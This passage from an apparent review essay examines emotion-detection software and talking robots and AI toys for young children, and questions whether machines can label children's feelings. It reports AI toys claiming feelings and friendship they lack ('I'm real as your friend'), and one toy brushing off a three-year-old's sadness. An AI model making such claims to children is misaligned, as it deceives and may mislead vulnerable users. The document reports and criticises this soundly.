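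The 73% therefore applies to items that experts had already agreed on once. All four experts gave the same answer for 1,381 of the original 3,668 items (38%). The last two experts agreed more often on posed expressions (78%) than on those brought on by the cartoons (69%), and more often on six-year-olds (76%) than on four-year-olds (71%). The children came from an acting agency, so other children's faces may well be harder to read.

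The experts had particular trouble agreeing on sadness. One of the last two called 288 items sad, and the other called 153 of these sad and 49 neutral. A robot that says "You look sad" to a child of this age is making a judgement on which two trained people often disagree.

### Baby FaceReader on 58 infants

Noldus trained Baby FaceReader 9, the infant version of its FaceReader software, on about 15,000 images of children aged 6 to 24 months. The program estimates the strength of each facial movement from 0 to 1 and combines several of these estimates into a valence score from −1 to 1. *Automated facial expression measurement in a longitudinal sample of 4- and 8-month-olds* (Zaharieva, Salvadori and colleagues, 2024) tested it on home videos of 58 infants, each filmed face to face with their mother, their father and a woman they didn't know. Trained coders had marked every moment as positive,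 negative or neutral, and the researchers treated these labels as correct.

They reported the results mainly as AUC, which can be calculated by counting pairs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the program scores three smiling moments 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, and three other moments 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. Pairing each smiling moment with each of the other three makes nine pairs. The 0.8 is higher than all three of the other scores, and the 0.5 and 0.3 are each higher than two, so the program ranks seven pairs correctly and the AUC is 7/9, or 0.78.

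The valence score separated positive moments from all others with an AUC of 0.81. Two human coders, compared with each other in the same way, reached 0.94 to 0.99. The program's AUC for telling negative moments from neutral ones was 0.58, and it was 0.49, no better than chance, when the researchers pooled all the moments instead of scoring each video separately. Zaharieva and colleagues caution that this ability was hard to measure because fewer than 5% of the moments were negative. Negative moments were rare partly because the researchers stopped filming infants who became extremely distressed and lost 20 recordings to fussiness.

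Single movements did better than the program's formula. The strength of the smile (AU12) alone separated positive moments from the rest with an AUC of 0.86, and lowered brows separated negative from neutral moments with an AUC of 0.79. The formula probably did worse partly because it counts parted lips towards both a positive and a negative score, and babies open their mouths both to laugh and to cry. Combinations that psychologists associate with unhappy babies were also unreliable. Lowered brows together with a pout were a sign of a neutral moment in these videos, though there were so few negative moments that this may not hold elsewhere.

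An AUC does not depend on how common an emotion is, so it can look good when most of the program's alarms would be wrong. At the threshold that worked best, the published figures imply that lowered brows caught about 67% of the negative moments and wrongly flagged about 20% of the neutral ones. Neutral moments were almost 13 times as common as negative ones. Leaving out the smiling moments,

precision = 0.67 / (0.67 + 12.7 × 0.20) = 0.21

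so only about one alarm in five would have been right.

The program also gave no reading for 15% of the moments, while human coders lost sight of the face in fewer than 1%. The share without a reading rose from 6% at four months to 26% at eight months, probably because older babies turn their heads more. A seven-year-old walking around a classroom would presumably be even harder to follow. Zaharieva and colleagues recommend hand-coding part of any set of recordings to check the software. That is practical in a laboratory, but a talking robot responds before anyone can check its reading.

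### Children who had been through an earthquake

Unlike infants, children of six to eight can try to say whether the software was right about their feelings. In *Association between facial expression and PTSD symptoms among young children*, Fujiwara, Mizuki and colleagues (2015) studied children of this age who had lived through the 2011 Great East Japan Earthquake. Many had seen the tsunami, lost someone close to them or had to leave home. The children watched two minutes of natural scenery and then two minutes of the TV comedy *Mr. Bean* while a camera recorded their faces for analysis by the ordinary version of FaceReader.

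To check the software, the researchers compared its readings with children's own ratings of how they felt after the comedy. In nine children who had not been exposed to trauma, the two correlated almost perfectly, at .98 for happiness and .96 for sadness. In 25 who had been exposed, the correlations were −.27 and .03, neither reliably different from zero.

Nine children is a very small sample, and the correlation may have been calculated from even fewer. With nine children, a correlation of .96 would have a p-value (the chance of a correlation at least this strong if there were no real link) far below .001. Fujiwara and colleagues report .040, which is the value for four children. Their other p-values for this group also fit a sample of four.

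If the difference between the groups is real, one explanation is emotional numbing, a symptom of post-traumatic stress in which people feel and show less. The main analysis covered 23 exposed children. Those whose parents reported more symptoms had more neutral faces during the comedy, although they did not rate it as less amusing. If numbing is the cause, a robot that relied on faces would be least reliable with some of the children a teacher would most want it to notice. Alternatively, the software may track children's feelings poorly in general, and the match in the small comparison group may have been due to chance. The study is too small to decide between these explanations.

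On average, FaceReader labelled the children sad for 36% of the time they watched the scenery and 25% of the time they watched *Mr. Bean*. They rated their amusement after the comedy at 3.9 on a scale from 0 to 5, so they probably didn't spend a quarter of it feeling sad. The software may have misclassified the slack or attentive face of a child watching a screen as sad. That would also make it less puzzling that the children with more symptoms had fewer "sad" readings, which the researchers found somewhat paradoxical.

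### A robot that danced for sad faces

*Advancing Emotionally Aware Child–Robot Interaction with Biophysical Data and Insight-Driven Affective Computing* (Faria, Godkin and Ayrosa, 2025) describes a system similar to the classroom robot. A Nao, a humanoid robot about 60 centimetres tall, led 14 children aged five to eight through a scripted ten-minute session of talk, imitation, simple tasks and dancing. Software classified each child's emotions from their face and voice. When a negative emotion had predominated for a minute, the robot stopped the activity and played a song or danced.

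The researchers report four accuracy figures, and what each one means depends on its labels:

| Figure | Tested on | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, offline: 92% | Pictures of 70 people posing and of six adults watching emotional videos | The expression requested, or the reaction the researchers expected from the video |
| Voices, offline: 98% | Two collections of emotional speech | The emotion assigned to each recording |
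| Faces, live: 85% | The 14 children | Not reported |
| Voices, live: 83% | The 14 children | Not reported |

The two offline figures come from the same collections that supplied the training data. For faces, these collections show how well the software reproduces adults' poses and the reactions that researchers expected from six people, which is not evidence of how well it works on children.

The live figures concern children, but Faria and colleagues do not report who judged which emotion each child's expression or tone of voice showed, how many moments they checked or how often each emotion occurred. If the labels came from someone watching the session, the 85% figure measures agreement with that observer. After each activity, the robot asked the children what they had felt, offering joy, fear, boredom, sadness, anger or "normal" as answers. These answers could be compared with the detector's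 results, but the researchers do not report how often the two matched.

The averages are also a poor measure of how well the software detects sadness. Accuracy was over 90% for happy and neutral faces, so it must have been lower for at least some other emotions, and negative expressions were too rare in these sessions to affect the average much. The voice software could not detect sadness because its only possible answers were angry, happy, surprised and neutral. It sometimes detected anger while the robot was dancing, but the researchers attributed this to surprise and excitement.

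Three girls, aged five, five and six, had negative readings for more than a minute, and their expressions became neutral or positive after the robot danced. The robot may have caused the change, but the study had no comparison group without the dancing, and a shy child often relaxes after a few minutes in a strange room with her mother nearby. Faria and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small and that each child took part only once. They plan to retrain the software on recordings of children.

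### Robots that ask instead of reading faces

The best case for using robots to learn about children's feelings comes from a Cambridge study in which the robot did not try to read faces. The University of Cambridge (2022) announced in a press release that robots can be better at detecting problems with children's mental wellbeing than reports from parents or from the children themselves. In the study, *Can Robots Help in the Evaluation of Mental Wellbeing in Children?*, a Nao robot asked 28 children aged 8 to 13 about happy and sad memories, had them describe pictures, and read two standard questionnaires to them. One of these, the Revised Children's Anxiety and Depression Scale, contains statements such as "You worry that something bad will happen to you", which the child answers with "never", "sometimes", "often" or "always". The children and their parents had already filled in the same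 scale online.

To compare these three ways of giving the scale, Abbasi and colleagues sorted the children into three groups by probable wellbeing and checked which version separated the groups best. In the enlarged study of 41 children, the robot's version separated the best-off group from the worst-off group on anxiety, panic, low mood and the total score. The children's online answers separated them only on anxiety and the total, and the parents' answers did not separate them on any measure.

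But the researchers had grouped the children by their scores on the other questionnaire the robot read out in the same session. A child who was gloomy that day, or more willing to admit things to a robot, would tend to score high on both questionnaires. The robot's version therefore had an advantage over the online ones, which some families had completed more than three weeks earlier. Within each group, the scores from the three versions did not differ significantly. The researchers did not compare any version with a clinician's diagnosis, so the study cannot show that the robot was more accurate. A fairer test would group the children by a psychologist's interview.

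The work does support the more modest claim that some children will tell a robot things they have not told anyone else in the study. The University of Cambridge reports that some of the 28 did this. Abbasi and colleagues also cite an experiment in which 60 children talked about bullying with either a human or a robot interviewer. Those who talked to the robot were more likely to report that other pupils had been teased about their looks. A child's answer to a robot is still a self-report, with the usual strengths and weaknesses. It could also supply labels for a detector. *A Longitudinal Study of Child Wellbeing Assessment via Online Interactions* (2024), in which 40 children talked to the robot over video calls in three sessions, proposes using the robot's questionnaires as ground truth.

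Children may also be nervous of the robot, which could affect their answers. Abbasi, Spitale and colleagues (2023), in *Humanoid Robots for Wellbeing Assessment in Children*, report that 89% of 37 children felt some anxiety towards the robot. The threshold for this was low, since a child counted as anxious if she chose anything other than "I do not feel anxiety at all" on even one of 11 items. The median score was 21, slightly less than a child would get by answering "I hardly feel any anxiety" every time.

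Having software judge the children has proved harder. The researchers used software to measure facial movements and voices in recordings of the sessions with the 41 children. Children with fewer signs of problems were more expressive on average, but that doesn't mean software can identify an individual child who is struggling. In an earlier paper, *Computational Audio Modelling for Robot-Assisted Assessment of Children’s Mental Wellbeing*, the researchers tried to model wellbeing from voice recordings of 26 children and concluded that speech features were reliable but might not be enough on their own.

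In *Robot-Led Vision Language Model Wellbeing Assessment of Children*, Abbasi, Dogan and colleagues (2025) compared how a vision-language model and a trained psychologist scored stories that children told a robot about pictures. The model was moderately reliable at recognising children who gave no cause for concern, but much less reliable at identifying those who did. It also raised significantly more false alarms about girls than about boys. Newer models may do better, but a school that used this one to decide which pupils should see a counsellor would miss some who needed help and refer too many girls who didn't.

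## What children believe when a machine reads their feelings

A seven-year-old who thinks a robot is a talking toy may just find it funny when the robot wrongly tells her, "You look sad." If she thinks it can see inside her, she may start to wonder whether she is sad after all. Researchers know a fair amount about what kinds of minds children think robots have, but much less about whether children believe what a robot tells them about their own feelings.

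### Ninety children meet Robovie

In *Robovie, You’ll Have to Go into the Closet Now*, Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) had 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 each spend about 15 minutes with a humanoid robot on wheels. Robovie shook hands, talked about coral, played I Spy and asked for a hug, which 94% of the children gave. Then a researcher interrupted the game and told Robovie to go into the closet. The robot objected that this was unfair and hurt its feelings, and just before the door closed it said it was scared. The sessions took place in 2007, according to WNYC Studios' *I, Robovie*. No robot could have managed such a conversation unaided at the time, so the researchers secretly controlled Robovie over a wireless network.

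Interviews lasting 50 minutes followed. The table gives the percentage of each age group who clearly said yes:

| Question | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Robovie intelligent? | 93% | 73% | 70% |
| Can Robovie be sad? | 70% | 73% | 46% |
| Does Robovie have feelings? | 67% | 70% | 43% |
| Can Robovie be your friend? | 83% | 87% | 60% |
| Could you trust Robovie with a secret? | 60% | 60% | 50% |
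| If you were sad, might you go to Robovie for comfort? | 53% | 60% | 52% |

Fewer of the 15-year-olds than the 9-year-olds believed the robot, Robovie, had feelings, but about as many would go to it for comfort. More of the 15-year-olds would go to Robovie for comfort than thought it had feelings, so at least a few would seek comfort from a robot they did not think had feelings. Telling a child that a robot has no feelings may therefore not stop her from confiding in it.

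Many children also did not place the robot in a familiar category. When the researchers asked whether Robovie was a living being, 14% said yes, 48% said no and 38% put it somewhere in between or said that it fitted neither. When asked about putting Robovie in the closet, 54% thought it was wrong. Nearly all thought it would be wrong to do that to a person, and all thought it would be fine to do it to a broom.

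These percentages come from children who had just heard the robot say it was hurt and frightened, and the robot seemed far more capable than it was. When the interviewer mentioned another child who thought a person at a computer was controlling Robovie, 81% said that child was wrong. The percentages might have been lower if the robot had never claimed to have feelings. But a language model could now supply much of Robovie's conversation without a hidden operator, so the experiment may be closer to what children meet today than it was to the robots of its time.

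During the session, Robovie complimented each child on their "orange" shoes, which were not orange. All the children remembered the mistake afterwards, but 58% had not corrected it. When asked why, 37% of these children said they had wanted to be polite or had found the situation awkward, and 18% thought the robot had seen the colour wrongly. One child said they had only just met Robovie and didn't want to "embarrass him". So a child who stays silent when a robot says "You look sad" may think the robot is wrong. Engineers who counted every uncorrected label as correct would overestimate their detector's accuracy, especially with polite children.

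The questions behind these figures did not cover whether Robovie could tell what a child was feeling, which is a separate matter from whether it can be sad.

### Three robots and the length of a line

In *Children conform, adults resist*, Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) tested how far children go along with robots that are plainly wrong. They used a method that the psychologist Solomon Asch devised in the 1950s, in which a participant says aloud which of three lines is the same length as another line. The answer is easy to see, but in 12 of the 18 rounds everyone else at the table, secretly working with the experimenter, first gives the same wrong answer. Asch's students went along with the group in about a third of those rounds.

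Vollmer and colleagues first tested 60 adults. Twenty did the task alone, 20 with three people who gave wrong answers, and 20 with three Nao robots. Adults made more mistakes with the people than alone, but not with the robots. The researchers then tested children aged seven to nine at a primary school in the Plymouth area of England, 21 alone and 22 with the robots. In the 12 rounds where the robots were wrong, the children with robots were less accurate than those alone. They did no worse in the other six rounds, so the robots had not simply distracted them.

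Of the wrong answers that children gave in those 12 rounds, 74% matched the robots' answer. This does not mean that the children followed the robots three times out of four. The test statistic in the paper corresponds to 65 wrong answers, 48 of them matching the robots', in 22 × 12 = 264 rounds. The children therefore gave the robots' answer in 18% of the rounds, and some of those answers were probably ordinary mistakes. The other 17 wrong answers went to the line that neither the robots nor the ruler would have picked. If ordinary mistakes fall equally on the two wrong lines, about 17 of the 48 matching answers were ordinary mistakes too, which leaves

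(48 − 17) / 264 = 12%

as a rough estimate of how often the robots changed a child's answer. For comparison, the adults gave the wrong answer of the human group in 29 of 240 rounds, also 12%, before any such correction. So the children went along with robots roughly as often as adults went along with people, and most of the time they trusted their eyes.

The adult result agrees with an earlier experiment by Brandstetter and colleagues, in which groups of people swayed adults but four Nao robots did not. The result for children comes from 22 pupils at one school. Vollmer and colleagues had no group of children who did the task with other children, so they cannot say whether robots have more or less influence than classmates. They also acknowledge that the pupils may have been deferring to the adult who had set up the robots and treated the robots as participants. A classroom robot would gain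 authority in the same way, because a school has put it there.

The Plymouth experiment shows that robots can change what children say about the length of a line. Researchers would have to test directly whether a robot can also change what a child thinks she feels. A child has a reason to trust herself more about her feelings, because only she has access to them, while everyone at the table can see the lines. She also has a reason to look for help, because a feeling may be vague or mixed, while the lines have an obvious right answer. The children in Plymouth also answered in front of three robots that all agreed, and some may have repeated what the robots said without believing it.

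### Who knows best how you feel?

A child gives more weight to a robot's opinion of her feelings if she doubts her own, and psychologists disagree about how early children see themselves as the authority on what they feel. Several earlier studies asked children questions such as "Who knows best when you are feeling tired?", and five- and six-year-olds tended to name their mother. If these answers reflected what the children believed, many children starting school would have little reason to contradict an adult about their own mood, or perhaps a machine that sounds like an adult.

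Later research suggests that the way the question was asked partly explains those answers. *Do children start out thinking they don't know their own minds?* (2009) had children rate how much each person knew, instead of choosing one person, and even five-year-olds tended to rate themselves above an adult. *Children's judgments about their own self-knowledge* replaced the general question with stories about particular occasions, in which a child either told their mother about a state or kept it to themselves. Participants aged 5 to 11 were more likely to name the child as the authority when the child had kept quiet. Their answers make sense if they were thinking about who had the information, since a mother who has heard "I'm tired" has it too.

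This suggests that with a robot, it matters whether a child thinks she has been observed. A child who believes that her feelings are private until she mentions them may resist a machine's label. But if adults have told her that the robot "can see how you feel", she may conclude that she has already given her feelings away. This is a guess, since these studies were about mothers and other adults, not machines.

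Younger children may also find it harder to check a robot's label against their own experience. *Development of Children's Understanding of Connections Between Thinking and Feeling* reports that five-year-olds, unlike eight-year-olds and adults, seldom explained a person's sudden change of mood by something the person had just thought. They also tended not to recognise that someone who feels sad is probably thinking sad thoughts. If a robot says "You look sad" when nothing sad has happened, an eight-year-old can search her thoughts for a reason and find none, but a five-year-old may not think to look there. The seven-year-old in the classroom is between these ages.

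### When the machine is wrong about you

*On Being Told How We Feel* (2018) describes an experiment that tested something close to the robot's remark with 64 adults, using electrical measurements of their skin. The researchers told one group that the data showed how "alert and engaged" they were, told another that the same type of data showed how "stressed" they were, and gave a third the data without a description. Either description could seem to fit the same signal because skin conductance tracks only arousal.

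The descriptions significantly changed how people judged their own emotions. Participants reported testing the system, but they still deferred to it. Some set aside their own judgement because they believed the system had information about their emotions that they lacked. In a survey of 188 people by the same researchers, many respondents expected automatic stress and emotion trackers to measure their experiences objectively, which may explain this belief.

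This is the best evidence that a machine's label can change what people think they feel, but it applies only partly to a machine saying "You look sad". A sensor on the skin looks more like a medical instrument than a camera in a toy does. The labels were also plausible for someone whose body was activated, and a label that clearly clashed with the person's mood might have had less effect.

Patchitt, Garfinkel and colleagues report in *Somatosensory false feedback biases emotional ratings through interoceptive embodiment* that misleading signals about people's own bodily arousal also biased the emotional importance they gave to things outside themselves. Here too the effect worked through the body, which people may find harder to dispute than a remark about their face.

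Children could be more or less suggestible than the 64 adults. Children conformed to robots that adults ignored, which suggests they would be more suggestible. But the adults in the skin experiment deferred partly because they had ideas about sensors and hidden data, which a young child may not have. In a simple direct test, children could privately mark how they felt, hear a robot give a randomly chosen label, and mark their feelings again, while a comparison group heard the same label from an adult. Keeping the answers private would help show whether children believed the label or were only being polite. The researchers would have to justify telling some contented children that they looked sad, which may be one reason to begin with "You look happy" or "You look calm".

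### Gabbo and the three-year-old who said "I'm sad"

Since these experiments, companies have put language models into soft toys and sold them to families. In March 2026, researchers at the University of Cambridge published a study of Gabbo, a talking soft toy made by Curio. The university's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes how they filmed 14 children playing with it at children's centres in London, then interviewed each child and a parent, using a drawing activity to help the children talk. The project concerned children up to the age of five in disadvantaged areas. The researchers also surveyed early-years educators and held workshops with them and with leaders of children's charities.

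Gabbo responds to speech and does not announce emotions it has detected, so the study is about how a machine handles feelings that children put into words. That should be easier than detecting unspoken feelings. When a five-year-old declared love for Gabbo, it replied with a "friendly reminder" to keep to "the guidelines provided". The child's words seem to have triggered a safety rule by mistake. When a three-year-old said "I'm sad", the toy misheard, as speech software often does with young children. It told the child not to worry, called itself "a happy little bot" and suggested that they keep the fun going.

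The researchers worry that the second reply may have signalled that the child's sadness was unimportant. They can't tell from one exchange whether the child took it that way. Emily Goodacre, who worked on the study, sees another risk if children tell a toy about their feelings instead of telling an adult. The toy may fail to comfort them, and no adult will know that they need comfort.

The children hugged and kissed Gabbo and said they loved it, and one suggested a game of hide-and-seek. Goodacre cautions that this might just be imagination, and children do say such things to teddy bears. In *A super-duper awesome pet*, a paper on three- to five-year-olds' play with this kind of toy, children were affectionate towards the toy and curious about what it could perceive. That curiosity is encouraging for anyone who wants to explain a sensor to a child, because the child may already be asking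 what the toy can perceive.

Spichak (2026) reports in *Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact of AI Toys* that Goodacre also raised the concern that children might not understand that the toy has no real emotions. The toy was inconsistent about this. It called itself happy in answer to a child who had just mentioned a real mood, but when a child told it to go to sleep, it said that it did not sleep, and when a three-year-old gave it an imaginary present, it said that it couldn't open it. An adult would probably play along with the pretending and be truthful when a child mentioned a real mood.

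### Eight children who argued back

Older children were much less respectful. In *Toys that listen, talk, and play*, Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) watched eight children aged 6 to 11 play with three Curio toys, Gabbo, Grem and Grok, over two sessions at the University of Washington. The children began with questions they might ask a new classmate, such as the toy's name, birthday and favourite number. When a toy said its favourite number was seven, they squealed, and a girl hugged it. Another child tickled a toy's toes and was disappointed that it didn't laugh.

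Then the toys stopped doing what the children wanted. A child could switch one off by saying "go to sleep" but not "go to bed". One boy complained that the toy "didn't listen to me like 26 million times". A girl who kept asking for a story concluded that "this thing does not work". The children shouted at the toys and shook them. They told one that it was under arrest and gave it sums until it failed, and a boy cheered when it did. According to UW News' *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy* (2026), they later called the toys "ugly" and "evil" and joked about throwing them into the ocean.

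This is good evidence that children don't simply believe whatever a talking toy says. They noticed failures, tested the toys' limits and drew conclusions. But they accepted some of what the toys said about themselves. When Grem said that it could not draw, a boy noted it down as a fact ("He cannot draw"). The children were most sceptical about things they could check, such as whether the toy had stopped talking. Only the child can check a label for her feelings, and we don't know whether she would test it as readily as the answer to a sum.

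The eight children were also not typical. They belonged to a group that regularly helps the university's researchers design technology, so they were used to criticising products in front of adults. Three of them used AI every day. They may have been annoyed because these toys worked badly, and they might have objected less to a robot that listened well. A child can be angry with a toy and still think it has a mind. A child who tells a toy that it is under arrest may be playing, or may think it is ignoring her on purpose.

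Younger children at home can be more obedient. Brookings' *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships* describes two children, aged five and six, who put a talking toy to bed among their stuffed animals. When its battery ran out, it told them to find a charger, and the five-year-old started searching the house for one. This is one family's experience, and looking for a charger is a sensible response to a flat battery, but it shows a child acting on a toy's statement about its own needs without asking an adult.

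### Toys that claim to care

Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews media and technology for families, tested the toys Grem, Bondu and Miko 3 in its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026). Adult testers, using accounts that gave a child's age as between 6 and 13, judged 27% of the toys' outputs unsuitable for children. They deliberately raised difficult subjects, so this figure is not an estimate of the share in ordinary play. In the organisation's survey, 4% of parents whose children used such toys reported that the toy had said something inappropriate, although a third were unsure.

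In the examples that involve feelings, the toys made claims about themselves. When a tester told Miko 3 "I love you", it answered that their chats "make me so happy". When a tester worried about spending too much time with Bondu, it insisted "I'm real as your friend". The testers were adults posing as children, so these exchanges cannot show how children respond, though after Robovie it is easy to imagine a nine-year-old believing such statements. Common Sense Media says that children of five and under cannot reliably tell AI from real people, but its tests did not examine this.

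Some toys also offer parents "insights" into a child's interests, development or emotional state. Common Sense Media found these unreliable because they are based on conversations with a single toy, which are a small part of a child's life. This feature is the closest these toys come to the classroom robot's "You look sad", but the parent receives the label and the child may never hear it. Because parents cannot feel what their child feels, they have less evidence to check the label against than the adults in the skin experiment had. A father who reads on his phone that his daughter has seemed sad may start treating her as sad, and she would then be getting the software's label from someone she has good reason to believe.

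### What a longer study would have to measure

All of these encounters were short. Robovie's lasted 15 minutes, the pupils in Plymouth took part during a single school day, and the children in Washington came twice. Spichak reports that the Cambridge researchers found only seven earlier studies of AI toys and young children, all published between 2019 and 2022, before toys with large language models became common. The evidence so far cannot show what happens to a child who hears a machine name her feelings every day for a year.

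A child might learn to ignore a robot's readings of her emotions, as people ignore a car's seat-belt chime. She might adopt the robot's words for her feelings, or check a screen before deciding how she feels. If nobody at home talks about feelings, the robot could also help by giving her a reason to start.

Theories of emotion differ on whether such an effect could change a child's feelings or only her words for them. If sadness is a basic emotion with its own brain mechanism, a robot that keeps calling a tired child sad could teach her the wrong word for her tiredness but wouldn't change the tiredness. If Barrett is right that the brain builds emotions partly from learned concepts, the label could become part of what she feels. To find out, researchers would have to follow children with and without such a robot, record how they describe their own feelings in private, and compare how often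 each group contradicts an adult who gets those feelings wrong.

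## What to tell a child about a detected emotion

Until researchers run such a study, anyone who builds a talking robot or puts one in a classroom has to rely on weaker evidence to decide what it should tell a child. The arguments against "You are sad" are strong, but not all of them are reasons for the robot to say nothing.

### Objections to stating an emotion as fact

The simplest objection is that the statement is often false. In the invented example of 1,000 checks, nearly three out of four flags were wrong, and an adult who was wrong that often would probably stop commenting on children's moods. Better detectors will weaken this objection but not remove it, because no camera can find sadness that doesn't show.

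Even a fairly accurate robot would compete with the child's authority over her own feelings. *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?* (2026) presents "affective sovereignty", a person's authority over their own emotions, as a consequence of the limits of measurement. One way to argue this is that nobody has an instrument that could prove the child wrong about what she feels, so the machine has no basis for overruling her.

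Parents often name their children's feelings for them, though, and a father who says "You're tired" to a screaming four-year-old is usually right. Children can be mistaken about their feelings or lack a word for them. But the father knows that she missed her nap, and he will drop the idea if she eats a sandwich and cheers up. The robot has only a picture of her face. The objection still holds, because the robot rarely knows enough to contradict a child.

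Young children are also less able than adults to challenge a device that senses emotions. McStay and Rosner (2021), in *Emotional artificial intelligence in children's toys and devices*, interviewed 13 people from companies, universities, health care and campaign groups in Britain, the United States and elsewhere about toys that sense emotions. Jag Minhas, of the emotion-sensing company Sensing-Feeling, pointed out that an adult can decline to use such a device, switch the function off or dispute its short list of emotions. McStay and Rosner think it is impossible to expect young children to dispute the list. Minhas feared that the result might be people with "a very confined set of personalities", and said that his own company would probably avoid building its technology into objects meant mainly for children. He was speculating about the effect on personality, and the children in Washington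 who shouted at their talking toys were not docile.

A child who hears "You look sad" whenever her mouth turns down may learn that a turned-down mouth means sadness, and then misjudge a classmate who is only concentrating. She may also conclude that her face reveals her feelings and start to guard her expressions. Josh Golin, of the Campaign for Commercial Free Childhood, told McStay and Rosner that adults do children a disservice when feelings are "no longer yours to share when you choose to share them". Preschool feelings charts teach much the same rule about faces, but nobody uses a chart as evidence of what a particular child is feeling.

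A company could also use the label to sell things or keep it on record. Ben Bland, who worked for the emotion-analytics company Sensum, expected data on negative emotions to be the most valuable because "people spend more when depressed". A toy that had just registered "sad" could promote a new accessory. Stephen Balkam, of the Family Online Safety Institute, worried that records of a child's emotions might later reach universities, health services and employers. Golin gave the example of a profile that marks a child as "prone to tantrums" long after the tantrums have stopped. These were warnings, not reports of actual cases. Rosner and McStay (2025), in *The Machine-Readable Child*, interviewed experts about children in Canada and again identified manipulation and children's ignorance of data collection as dangers.

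Strictly, the last objection is to detecting emotions, not to telling the child about them. A toy that didn't tell the child could collect the same data, and the child would know less about what was collected.

### Reasons to tell her something

A child who can say "I'm disappointed" will get help more easily than one who can only throw her book. Children learn such words from other people, and a robot could teach some of them too by supplying the right word at the right moment. Amelia Vance, of the Future of Privacy Forum, told McStay and Rosner that a talking toy such as Dino, which used IBM's Watson software, might help children work out how to calm down.

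But a child learns a word from a label only if the label is used on the right occasions. A child would struggle to learn "red" from someone who was wrong about the colour three times out of four.

Practice in naming feelings doesn't need a detector either. *Designing Social Robots for Inclusive Child Wellbeing Assessment* (2026) describes a planned activity in which a robot shows a happy, nervous or surprised face and asks when the child last felt like that and what she usually does about it. The child says what she felt, so the robot doesn't have to infer it. Even this activity may go wrong. The project concerned children with language disorders and children whose families had fled their homes, and the researchers' discussion questions included whether talking about emotions was appropriate for refugee children who might have experienced trauma.

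Another reason to tell children about a detected emotion is that they need practice in doubting machines, since they may meet emotion detectors later in job interviews. Georgia Tech reported in July 2025 on workshops in Atlanta where members of the public tried a face-based detector the researchers had built. It rated one researcher's face as 82.35% surprise, 11.42% disgust, 6.1% neutral and 0.13% happy. Many participants rejected the idea that anyone can infer an emotion from an expression alone. The analysis was unfinished, and people who attend such workshops may already be sceptical. The workshops were still a reasonable way to learn, because everybody knew that the detector was being tested. A child has no such cue when a classroom robot comments on her mood in earnest.

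### Glasses that name other people's expressions

The best evidence that a machine's emotion labels can help children comes from Superpower Glass, a program for Google's smart glasses. *A Review of and Roadmap for Data Science and Machine Learning* describes how an autistic child wears the glasses while interacting with a parent. The software classifies the parent's facial expression and immediately gives the child a cue about the emotion. Some children said wearing the glasses was like putting on their "superpowers".

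Medical Xpress' *Digital intervention ups socialization in children with autism* (2019) describes a randomised trial of the glasses by Catalin Voss of Stanford University and colleagues. They enrolled 71 autistic children aged 6 to 12, nearly all boys, who were already receiving applied behaviour analysis, a standard therapy. They randomly assigned 40 to use the glasses as well, while the other 31 continued with the therapy alone. They asked the families with glasses to hold four 20-minute sessions a week at home for six weeks.

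At the end, the children with glasses scored 4.58 points higher than the others on the socialisation part of the Vineland Adaptive Behavior Scales, which measures everyday social skills. That is about as much as the standard therapy achieves. Judging by the published figures, the true average benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 7.8 points. Because testing four main measures raises the risk of a false positive, the researchers required a p-value below 0.0125 (0.05/4) for each. The Vineland result met this threshold, at 0.005. The other three measures also favoured the glasses but missed it, and Psychiatric News (2019) reports that the gain on the Social Responsiveness Scale was not significant.

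The trial has weaknesses. OrthoAtlanta's *Smartphone App May Boost Social Skills in Kids With Autism* reports that the scores came from a parent questionnaire. The parents knew whether their child had the glasses, and those who had put in eight hours of sessions had reason to look for improvement. Katherine Sullivan, a child psychiatry specialist at NYU Langone Health who was not involved in the trial, asked whether the gains would last. Some of the researchers had financial ties to Cognoa, a health technology company, according to Medical Xpress.

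The comparison group had no extra sessions, so the benefit may have come from eight hours of a parent's attention rather than from the labels. Voss and colleagues suggested that the glasses might work by getting children to look at faces, by teaching them to recognise emotions, or both. A third group could help separate these explanations by wearing the same glasses in the same sessions, with software that signalled only that a face was in view. If these children improved as much as those who were shown emotion labels, the labels would be unnecessary.

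An earlier home trial leaves the same question open. In *Exploratory study examining the at-home feasibility of a wearable tool*, 14 families kept the glasses for 4 to 19 weeks. The children's social scores and emotion recognition improved, and 12 families noticed more eye contact, but there was no comparison group. Children who had the glasses for longer did not improve more. The researchers took this as a possible sign that the system worked equally well regardless of time, but the gains could also have had another cause, and 14 families are too few to tell.

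Neither trial tested a machine that tells a child about the child's own emotion. When the glasses wrongly label a mother's face "angry", she can say, "I'm not angry, I've got a headache." The mistake does little harm and may start a useful conversation. When a robot labels the child's emotion, only the child can correct it, and the child may be the person least sure of the answer. Some autistic children find it hard to identify their own feelings, so a label may be especially tempting for them and their parents. But success at labelling a parent's expressions is no evidence that the software can label an autistic child's.

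### What schools already teach

Three published lessons let children examine emotion detection without using a robot that comments on their moods. They differ most in where the right answer comes from.

Digital Technologies Hub's *Can AI guess your emotion?* is an Australian lesson for children from school entry to Year 4. Pupils act out emotions from cards and list the features of each, such as pinched eyebrows and downturned lips for sadness. They then use Teachable Machine, a Google website that learns to sort webcam pictures. They train it on pictures of the empty background, happy emojis and sad emojis, then hold up an emoji to see how the program labels it. In the example, it labels a smiling emoji "Happy" and the bar beside the word reaches 100%. Teachers explain to younger pupils that a full bar means the AI is very sure and a partly filled one means it is not quite sure.

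The lesson protects privacy well because its instructions tell pupils not to record themselves or anyone else. It also includes an instructive mistake, in which a program trained on emojis that filled the screen got a small one wrong. Pupils can find the cause and fix it by adding emojis of different sizes to the training data.

The teacher begins by asking whether a computer could work out if the pupils are happy, sad or angry, and then swaps their faces for drawings. But a smiling emoji is happy by definition, because there is no person behind it who could feel otherwise. A six-year-old could easily leave thinking that a computer can be 100% sure how she feels. It would help if a pupil drew a smiling emoji while thinking about something that annoyed her, held it up, and asked the class what they could learn about her from the program's answer. The class could also hold up a banana, which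 the program would have to label as background, happy or sad, perhaps with a nearly full confidence bar.

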